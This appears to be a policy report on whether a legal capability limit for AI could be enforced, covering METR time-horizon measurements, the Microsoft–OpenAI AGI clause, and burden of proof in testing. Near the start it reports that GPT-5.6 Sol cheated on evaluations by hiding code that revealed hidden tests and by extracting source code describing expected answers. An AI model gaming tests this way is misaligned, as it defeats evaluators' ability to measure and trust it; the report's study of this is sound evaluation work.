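| GPT-5.6 Sol | cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
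| GPT-5.6 Sol | cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Mythos Preview would probably be illegal, but its interval extends below ten hours, and the law would need a rule for such cases. The model would be legal if the law instead used an 80% success rate, at which its horizon is only about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Since adding Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

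Another difficulty is that models can cheat on the tests. METR (2026) reports detecting more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another task, Sol extracted source code that described the expected answer.

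METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, so the upper end of the interval rises to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. All three are above ten hours, but under a 12-hour limit, whether Sol was legal would depend on the scoring rule.

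There is a case for each scoring rule. A legislature that fears hacking might see Sol's discovery of the hidden tests as the kind of ability it wants to catch. But stealing an answer isn't evidence that a model can do ten hours of engineering. Under a ceiling, though, METR's usual rule would give a developer who wanted to stay below ten hours less reason to train a model not to cheat, because each time the model cheats on a task it could have done honestly, its measured horizon gets shorter.

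An inspector could fix the fault in the test and run the model again, which would give better evidence than any rule for scoring the old attempt. METR removed or rewrote some tasks in the January update partly because models could easily exploit them. It also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might help.

Despite the unreliable figures, METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. That is reasonable expert judgment, but a court would find it harder to check than a number. METR's evaluation was also less independent than a legal inspection would need to be, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

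A change in how the horizon is calculated can also change whether a model is legal. METR (2026) explains in a March note that it had made a mistake in regularization, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves when there are few data. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A model previously measured at 12 hours could have fallen to 9.6 hours and become legal without a new test.

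A government inspector would also have to test every model that might be over the limit, which METR doesn't attempt. METR usually needs one to two weeks per model and says it doesn't have enough staff to cover every release. Its page had no estimate for some models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Thirty-one long tasks

The intervals are wide mainly because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original set. That increase reduced the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 21 hours to 12.

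A small group of tasks can also distort the curve at shorter task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in almost 60% of its attempts at one- to two-hour tasks, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours long.

Many of the human times are uncertain too. METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all tasks have no valid measured time, in some cases because too few people succeeded.

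METR's calculation also leaves out the time spent by people who failed. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. If one person solves a problem in six hours and another gives up after twelve, METR records six, although the typical person would probably need longer. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that accounting for failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28–47%. With that correction, a system with a measured horizon of eight hours would have a horizon of 10.2 to 11.8 hours and would break the law.

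ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people's times. Such an error could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a true horizon of ten hours might appear as anything from about 4 to 23 hours. None of the changes tested moved the doubling time by more than 10%. The calculation could not show whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might affect the trend.

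Kwa and colleagues likewise had more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon. If the chosen tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon rises, but the rate of growth stays about the same. That makes the chart more useful for tracking progress than for enforcing a limit, since a limit depends on a particular model's horizon.

Lawmakers might set a higher limit to be sure of catching only very powerful systems. Kwa and colleagues write that they can't rule out that a system with a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, could transform society or cause a catastrophe. But their longest task takes about 30 hours, so METR would first need much longer tasks. Timing four people on each of ten one-month tasks would take 6,680 hours of work, compared with 2,529 hours for all the human attempts in the original study. Some people would fail or quit. In the month the others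 needed to finish, the best models' horizons would grow by about 11% at the slowest rate in the table and 26% at the fastest.

METR has been trying to extend the range of task lengths it can measure. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. These tasks would allow a limit to be set at longer task lengths, but an estimated time is weaker evidence than a measured one if a developer challenges the result.

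The update also includes more open-ended work, and models did worse on it. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What the hours leave out

METR's tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but a law against AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks would cover far more than software. METR responds that other intellectual fields show similar growth. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months.

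But AI does well in those fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the difference were a factor of 1,000, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about a minute in its weakest field. A legislature would then have to choose one field or combine the horizons of many, and to combine them it would again have to decide how to weight them.

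In some fields, task length hardly predicts whether AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that this was true of understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found only a weak relationship across a broad range of paid work, which they also cite. Watching a long video to count how often a door opens takes a person hours but requires little skill. METR tries to exclude such cases by requiring that a task can't easily be split into independent parts. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

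Even on METR's software tasks, difficulty doesn't always rise steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose fairly steadily elsewhere. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship will stay steady for tasks longer than the current ones. If 10-hour and 40-hour tasks were almost equally hard, a slight improvement could take a model from well below a 20-hour limit to well above it.

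Critics also object that the tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and unrealistic, and describes the people METR timed as a very small, biased sample of the METR authors' peers. METR has acknowledged much of the first complaint. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work often depends on other people and on results that software can't check. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR also says that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

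In reply to a related objection, METR says that its hours describe a newcomer's work. In an experiment with METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor ten hours might therefore take a maintainer about half an hour to two hours. AI's results matched predictions based on the contractors' times. "Ten hours" in a statute would therefore have to mean ten hours for someone new to the project.

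Records of actual work give much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. An extrapolation from METR's chart and Epoch AI's index gives horizons of about nine and six hours respectively, or 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI figure is less exact than it looks because it includes Naam's allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

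According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By that measure, they would be well below a limit set at 50% success on ten-hour tasks. The type of work matters at least as much as its length, since the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring the training of models but only 25% of tasks writing code to run them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks from its own office and that none met its standard for an employee.

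A regulator could base the limit on such workplace records, which are more realistic than METR's tasks. But OpenAI cautions that its success rates also depend on which tasks employees choose to give the agents. As models improve, people may give them harder work, so the measured horizon could stay the same. A developer could even lower the measured horizon by assigning its agents more tasks they were likely to fail.

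A more dependable version of METR's limit would compare each new model with an older one on the same tasks. The law might forbid models with a horizon more than four times that of a named model. If the human times were all wrong by the same factor, both horizons would change by that factor and their ratio would stay the same. But the limit would no longer describe a human level of ability, and the tasks would still have to be long enough to measure the new model's horizon. Four times Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 64 hours, about twice the length of the longest task in METR's original set.

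## What happened when Microsoft and OpenAI wrote AGI into a contract?

For years, Microsoft's contractual rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built human-level AI, or AGI, so the companies needed a way to decide when that had happened. They changed the method several times, and in April 2026 they seem to have abandoned the AGI condition.

### A charter becomes a contract

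OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like the bills in Congress, it doesn't say which humans it means or how to count the work. This vagueness did little harm while the Charter only described a research organization's mission.

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) traces the wording from that announcement through the companies' later statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

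Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and reportedly worried that it would declare AGI prematurely, which OpenAI could have used to end or change Microsoft's rights.

The two companies' opinions about AI matched their interests. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella doubted that reaching such a benchmark was possible. Both may have been sincere, but a judge would have learned little about the technology from their opinions.

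A 2023 agreement reportedly contained a more concrete test. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under this test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion, according to the documents. This report is compatible with Fortune's if OpenAI judged whether its own systems had that ability.

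A profit target made some sense in this contract, though it is an odd definition of intelligence. The investors presumably cared less about what counted as intelligence than about losing the technology before they had recovered their money.

### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025 the companies ended OpenAI's sole authority to decide whether AGI had been reached. Under the new agreement, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The agreement also made fewer rights depend on AGI, and an amendment of 27 April 2026 reduced the number further. The table compares the terms that the companies published on the two dates.

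| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI | through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | until AGI | none; the licence is non-exclusive |
| Sale of access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, until AGI | through any cloud provider |
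| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | until the panel verified AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |

Under the October terms, Microsoft would have kept its most basic right, to use OpenAI's models, whatever the panel decided. It would also have kept its rights to model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, because the agreement did not count these as research methods.

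The revenue payments still gave both companies a large stake in the panel's decision. Quartz (2026) cites a source who told CNBC that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If that revenue were $50 billion a year, each year's delay in verifying AGI would have earned Microsoft $10 billion. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have benefited indirectly from money that OpenAI kept, which lowers its net gain from a year's delay to roughly $7.3 billion.

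The October agreement also contained something close to a capability ceiling. It let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds. The announcement describes these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, but gives no number. To limit work that was still under way, the companies used compute, which engineers can measure.

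In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, and Microsoft published a joint statement that these did not change the October terms. Willison quotes OpenAI's version, which adds that the contractual definition of AGI remained the same. The October announcement did not include that definition, so an outsider can't tell whether the panel would have applied the Charter, the profit test or something else. The panel would have needed accountants and market analysts to apply the profit test, but people who know how to compare AI with human workers to apply the Charter.

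### Does AGI still trigger anything?

Microsoft (2026) says the April amendment makes OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Its statement does not mention AGI or the panel. The Decoder reports that the deal eliminated the AGI clause, and Quartz says that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out its obligations. Willison also concludes that the clause is dead, though he adds "as far as I can tell".

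Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to research methods would have ended early if the panel verified AGI. The April statement doesn't say what happened to that rule. But Tech Trenches quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying in September 2026 that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". Brockman is in a position to know, so AGI very probably no longer triggers any terms of the companies' contract.

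### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

At a press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). He ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

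Brockman was less definite about the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the model that crossed most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. OpenAI had at first expected a moment that everyone would recognize as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". The lack of a clear moment would have been awkward under the old contract, which needed a specific day for payments and exclusive rights to end.

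OpenAI didn't formally claim AGI in its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Information Age reports that Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance. A year earlier, Microsoft could have lost its rights as a result of such a declaration.

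Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the more favourable software. The ARC Prize foundation saw meaningful progress but said, "We are not claiming that it is AGI," according to Information Age. The reason, according to Business Standard, is that the benchmark's games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of intelligence. He expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

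If the panel had been asked to judge Astra by the Charter's definition, it would have found some support for "highly autonomous". On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. But these scores only compare Astra with another model, and the Charter's definition requires a comparison with people.

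The most relevant evidence on "economically valuable work" would have been GDPval, OpenAI's own test based on 44 occupations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left it out of the launch materials. Even a high score might not have settled whether the model was AGI, because GDPval's headline figure counts ties in the AI's favour, while the Charter requires AI to "outperform" people.

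The panel would also have needed a deadline for changes to the evidence because, according to TNW, OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch.

Neither company has announced any contractual step in response to Brockman's remarks, and his own answer implies that there was none to take.

### Four ways to decide

Over the life of the clause, the companies relied on OpenAI's judgement, a sum of money, a panel and finally the calendar.

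| Method | What it measured | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own judgement | whether OpenAI was willing to declare AGI | what evidence it needed, and how Microsoft could object |
| Profits of about $100 billion | the earning power of OpenAI's systems | whether the systems could do what people can |
| Expert panel | whether outsiders agreed with OpenAI's declaration | who the experts were, what evidence they could demand and how sure they had to be |
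| Dates in 2030 and 2032 | the passage of time | whether OpenAI has built AGI |

OpenAI was well placed to judge whether it had built AGI, since a developer knows its own systems best. The contract gave OpenAI a reason to misuse that knowledge, though it might also have hesitated to make a claim that its largest partner and outside scientists would immediately attack.

The profit test could have counted a system that wasn't AGI or missed one that was. A popular chatbot might earn $100 billion from subscriptions and advertising without outperforming people at most work. A system that did outperform them might earn very little if competitors sold similar ones cheaply, or if its developer used it only for research. The test would also have required someone to forecast sales and costs because, as The Information described it, the systems needed only the "ability" to generate the profits. If the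 test had required actual profits, an accountant could have checked them, but only after OpenAI had been selling the systems for some time.

A panel is a better way to keep the decision away from people who profit from it, but only if its members are independent. Three days after the Astra launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies chips to OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions, and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which reports the exchange, criticizes Marcus too, because he helped write a definition of AGI but then turned to ten requirements he had named in a bet. Forrester thinks several of those requirements describe something closer to superintelligence.

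Huang has a commercial interest in one answer, and Marcus may have a financial or at least a reputational interest in the other. A panel that agreed with Huang would presumably have verified AGI, while one that agreed with Marcus would have refused. The October announcement doesn't specify who would choose the members or what would happen if they disagreed. The contract may have covered some of this, but as TechRadar noted, the announcement stated only that a panel would verify the declaration.

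Dates avoid these problems because both companies can tell when 2030 ends without measuring anything about AI. OpenAI will keep paying until then or until it reaches the cap, whether it builds AGI in 2027 or never builds it. Each company accepted some risk to avoid arguing about the definition of AGI.

OpenAI apparently never gave the panel a declaration to verify, so this history doesn't show that a panel can't recognize AGI. The companies also had other reasons to renegotiate in April. OpenAI became free to sell through any cloud provider, and Microsoft stopped sharing its revenue with OpenAI. Still, Microsoft said that certainty and greater predictability were aims of the amendment. Both companies had good lawyers and close access to the technology, and they chose not to let billions of dollars depend on an expert verdict about AGI.

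### Would the same methods work for a ban?

The contract gave OpenAI a reason to declare that it had reached AGI, whereas a ban would give a developer a reason to deny crossing the limit. This difference matters most for the panel, which could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. That was reasonable when the company with the most information had a motive to come forward. A statute that copied this arrangement would never apply, because no developer would volunteer that it had built an illegal system. Under a ban, the panel would need the power to open a case itself and demand access to the model.

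A ban would also change what executives say. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* notes that Sanders announced his plan to ban superintelligence on the same day Brockman welcomed the AGI era. The summary that Sanders and Casar published that day covers AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. If the plan had already been law, a prosecutor might have quoted Brockman's personal belief as an admission.

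Executives would soon learn to say the opposite. Regulators wouldn't lose much reliable evidence, because executives already have other reasons to claim AGI. Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

Under the contract, Microsoft had a financial reason to challenge a premature declaration of AGI, and its rights to the research methods would have helped it do so. Under a ban, a developer's investors and business partners would usually want the same ruling as the developer. A rival might be glad to accuse the developer, but it would seldom have access to the model and might fear that a strict ruling would be applied to its own product next. The regulator would therefore have to do most of the work of challenging the developer.

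Microsoft and OpenAI could tolerate a vague clause partly because they could rewrite it whenever it became inconvenient, and they published new terms twice in six months. A wrong decision about whether AGI had been achieved would have cost one company money that the other could repay. A criminal statute applies to people who never agreed to its terms, and a mistake could send one of them to prison. It has to state beforehand what it forbids, and American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for an ordinary person to understand. Congress can amend an unclear definition, but it can't punish people under the new version for work that was legal when they did it.

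A legislature could still use a panel if it published the tests and thresholds first. It could also limit the crime to continuing to use or improve a system after the panel had ruled against it. Everyone would then have fair notice. But the panel would be ruling on a system that already existed, and the Sanders–Casar bill is supposed to stop anyone from building such a system.

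## Who must prove that the limit was crossed, and how surely?

A panel, agency or jury deciding whether an AI system has crossed a limit will often have inconclusive test results. The burden of proof determines which side loses in that case, and the standard of proof sets how sure the decision-maker must be. For a system near the human level, these rules can affect the decision more than its score does.

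Suppose experts solve 60% of tasks of a certain kind, and a law forbids any system that solves more. An inspector tries a system on 100 of these tasks. Even a system whose true success rate is exactly 60% will seldom score exactly 60, because it will find some sets of 100 tasks easier than others. The standard error, a measure of how much such scores typically vary, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

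Suppose also that the law allows a 5% risk of error. If the possible scores follow a bell curve, a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of scoring more than 8.1 points (1.645 standard errors) above 60. The regulator therefore needs a score of at least 69 to prove that the system is above the limit. By the same calculation, the developer needs a score of 51 or less to prove that it is not. If the score is from 52 to 68, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses. With 1,000 tasks, this range is about 575 to 625.

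The next table shows how often a 100-task test would lead to a ban under each rule.

| System's true success rate | Chance of a ban if the regulator must prove "above" | Chance of a ban if the developer must prove "not above" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (lawful) | almost none | 38% |
| 60% (lawful) | 4% | 96% |
| 65% (unlawful) | 23% | over 99% |
| 70% (unlawful) | 63% | over 99% |

A larger test helps whichever side has the burden of proof. With 1,000 tasks, a regulator could show that the 65% system crossed the limit about 95% of the time, and the developer of the 50% system could almost always show that it had not.

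### What makes a score uncertain

These figures assume that the tasks are unrelated, that the system tries each one once and that the inspector knows the human score exactly. Real tests rarely meet all three conditions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set, so the score is an estimate of an underlying skill. The estimate is less precise if the questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

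The same thing could happen to the 100-task test. Suppose its tasks come from 20 scenarios with five tasks each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is then larger by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

The 100 tasks provide only as much information as 33 unrelated ones, and the undecided scores run from 47 to 73.

A model may also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. An inspector can reduce this source of error by running the test several times and averaging the results:

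variance of the score = (variation between tasks + variation between attempts ÷ R) ÷ N

Here N is the number of tasks and R is the number of attempts at each. More attempts shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, making two attempts at each question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and making four cuts it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. If the same proportions held in the 100-task test, even unlimited attempts would reduce the 8.1-point margin only to about 4.7 points.

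*ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each configuration 30 times. It calculated that nine runs are enough to show that results vary too much between runs for a reliable comparison. Each of ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra came from a single run.

A legislature could avoid the first term in the formula by making the 100 tasks themselves the legal limit. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which studies programming tests, explains that only the variation between attempts remains when the goal is to measure performance on the benchmark itself. With ten attempts per task and Miller's figures, the margin would be about two points instead of eight. But the law would then allow a system to outperform experts at any task other than those 100.

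The human score is also an estimate. Suppose it is the average of 20 people's scores, which have a standard deviation of 15 points. Its standard error is then 15 ÷ √20, or about 3.4 points, and the inspector has to combine this with the error in the system's score.

| Test | Scores that prove neither side's case |
|---|---|
| 100 unrelated tasks, human score known exactly | 52–68% |
| 100 tasks in 20 related groups, human score known exactly | 47–73% |
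| 100 unrelated tasks, human score from 20 people | 51–69% |
| 1,000 unrelated tasks, human score known exactly | 57.5–62.5% |
| 1,000 unrelated tasks, human score from 20 people | 54–66% |

The small number of people makes little difference with 100 tasks, but with 1,000 it more than doubles the undecided range, and adding more tasks would hardly narrow that range. A regulator that already has a large test would do better to recruit more people than to add tasks.

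Giving the people and the system the same tasks can also make the comparison more precise. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because the difference between them then depends less on whether the test happened to be easy. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, this halves the variance of the difference. The method also works for comparing people with a system, but it would probably help less, because people and machines often find different things hard.

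### Small tests and the wrong tasks

The bell curve is a poor approximation for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of systems whose true ability they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The usual method fails when a system gets everything right or everything wrong, because it gives a standard error of zero.

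Suppose a system fails all 20 tasks in a test of some rare skill. The usual interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 0%, as if 20 failures proved that the system could never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend using either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian calculation, both of which give an upper end of about 16%. The range of 52 to 68 in the first example is sound, because it was effectively calculated with Wilson's method and an exact calculation gives the same range.

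Tests of the most advanced AI are often this small because their questions are expensive to write. Bowyer and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics contest with 15 problems, and MLE Bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions. Splitting a large benchmark into domains, as the phrase "most domains" requires, also produces small tests. Some categories of FrontierMath had fewer than three problems.

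Calculated intervals can be very wide, as with METR's 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, and they still omit the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Miller's imaginary larger set contains only more questions of the same kind. GPT-5.5 matched professionals on 84.9% of GDPval's tasks and 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. If each task counts as one result, the 95% intervals are about plus or minus five points for GDPval's public set and three for the Remote Labor Index. The two intervals are far apart, and neither includes the uncertainty about which benchmark better represents human work. No formula can calculate that uncertainty, because it depends on what the law means by "cognitive tasks".

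### How hard is it to prove "all"?

The Future of Life Institute's wording, "essentially all cognitive tasks", makes the regulator's job much harder if the regulator has to prove it. Suppose an inspector divides cognitive work into 50 domains and tests each one separately. A system truly leads in all of them, and each test has a 90% chance of detecting the lead. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 50 succeed is

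0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

An inspector who used this method would clear a superhuman system 199 times out of 200. To have a 90% chance of proving that the system leads in all 50 domains, each test would need a 99.8% chance of success, which requires far more tasks per domain. The tests may not be independent, because a very strong system could lead by a wide margin in every domain and pass nearly all of them. The problem is most serious for a system that is only slightly better than people in some domains.

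A lead in "most" domains is much easier to prove than a lead in "all" of them. The same 50 tests would almost certainly detect a lead in at least 26 domains, and about 99% of the time they would detect a lead in at least 40 domains. A legislature that wanted to ban only very broad systems could therefore require proof in 40 of the 50 domains rather than all of them, though this would also ban some systems with real weaknesses.

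Moving the burden to the developer creates the opposite problem. Under a rule about "all" domains, the developer would only need to prove that there is one domain in which its system is not ahead of people. Suppose the system is barely ahead in all 50 domains, and each domain's test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing that it isn't. If the developer may rely on whichever result helps its case most, the chance that at least one test wrongly clears the system is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

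The usual correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% for each domain. In the example with 100 tasks and a human score of 60%, the developer would then need a score of 44 or less instead of 51. The law could also require the developer to name the domain before the test.

### Which mistake is worse?

A regulator can mistakenly ban a system that the law permits or allow one that it forbids. With the same evidence, a rule that makes one mistake less likely makes the other more likely, so reducing both requires better evidence.

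If someone could put a number on the cost of each mistake, the right standard would follow from a short calculation. Let F be the cost of wrongly banning a system and M the cost of wrongly permitting one. A ban has the lower expected cost if the probability that the system is over the limit exceeds

F ÷ (F + M)

If banning a lawful system is as bad as missing a forbidden one, the regulator should act when the system is more likely than not to be over the limit. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that banning a lawful system is ten times as bad as missing a forbidden one, the regulator should be about 91% sure before acting. If missing a forbidden system is 1,000 times as bad as banning a lawful one, a 0.1% chance that the system is over the limit is enough to act.

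Supporters of a ban think M is enormous. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, writes that humanity will get no second opportunity to avoid engineering its own extinction. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every country. If they are right, a regulator who wrongly allows a system can't correct the mistake, so waiting for convincing evidence could be fatal. A wrongful suspension, by contrast, can be lifted once better tests show the system is within the limit.

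This is a strong argument for acting on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't establish how incomplete the evidence may be. Outperforming experts at most tasks is not in itself a catastrophe, so the size of M depends on how likely a system above the limit is to cause one, and people disagree about that. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten will want a very different standard of proof from someone who thinks it is one in ten thousand, even if they agree on how the test works. An extremely large M would also justify banning systems that are almost certainly below the limit, and in that case a legislature might as well lower the limit openly.

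A wrongful ban can also cause permanent harm. If the banned system would have helped researchers find a drug two years sooner, lifting the ban later cannot help the patients who died in those two years.

The case for requiring the regulator to prove its claim is strongest when a person's liberty is at stake. Criminal courts in Britain and the United States presume defendants innocent and require the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Defendants should also have been able to tell beforehand that their conduct was a crime. An engineer whose system scored 58 on the company's own 100-task test might have believed the system was lawful, although a system with a true rate of 65% would score 58 or less about 9% of the time.

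A flagged system can be much less than 95% likely to be unlawful, even if the test has only a 5% risk of flagging a lawful one. Suppose inspectors test 100 systems. Ninety-five have a true success rate of exactly 60%, which is lawful, and five have a rate of 70%. With the 69-point threshold, the inspectors would flag about four lawful systems and three unlawful ones, so more than half of the accused developers would be innocent. Most real lawful systems would be further below the limit and would seldom be flagged by chance. But the probability of guilt would still depend on how many systems are near the limit as well as on the test, and a court would need other evidence to judge that probability.

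Governments often act on beliefs that are too uncertain to support a conviction. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham made controlling AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. The forecast is a reasonable basis for that decision, but a prosecutor could not use it to show that a particular model had crossed a limit.

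### The European presumption

The European Union already makes developers of the largest models argue that their models fall outside a category that carries extra duties. The AI Act places these duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

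The European Commission's *Article 52* page explains how a provider can contest its model's classification as a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its classification.

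The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that the provider must produce the evidence against the presumption. This evidence should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission then assesses whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safety measures don't count as a reason to remove a model from the category. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

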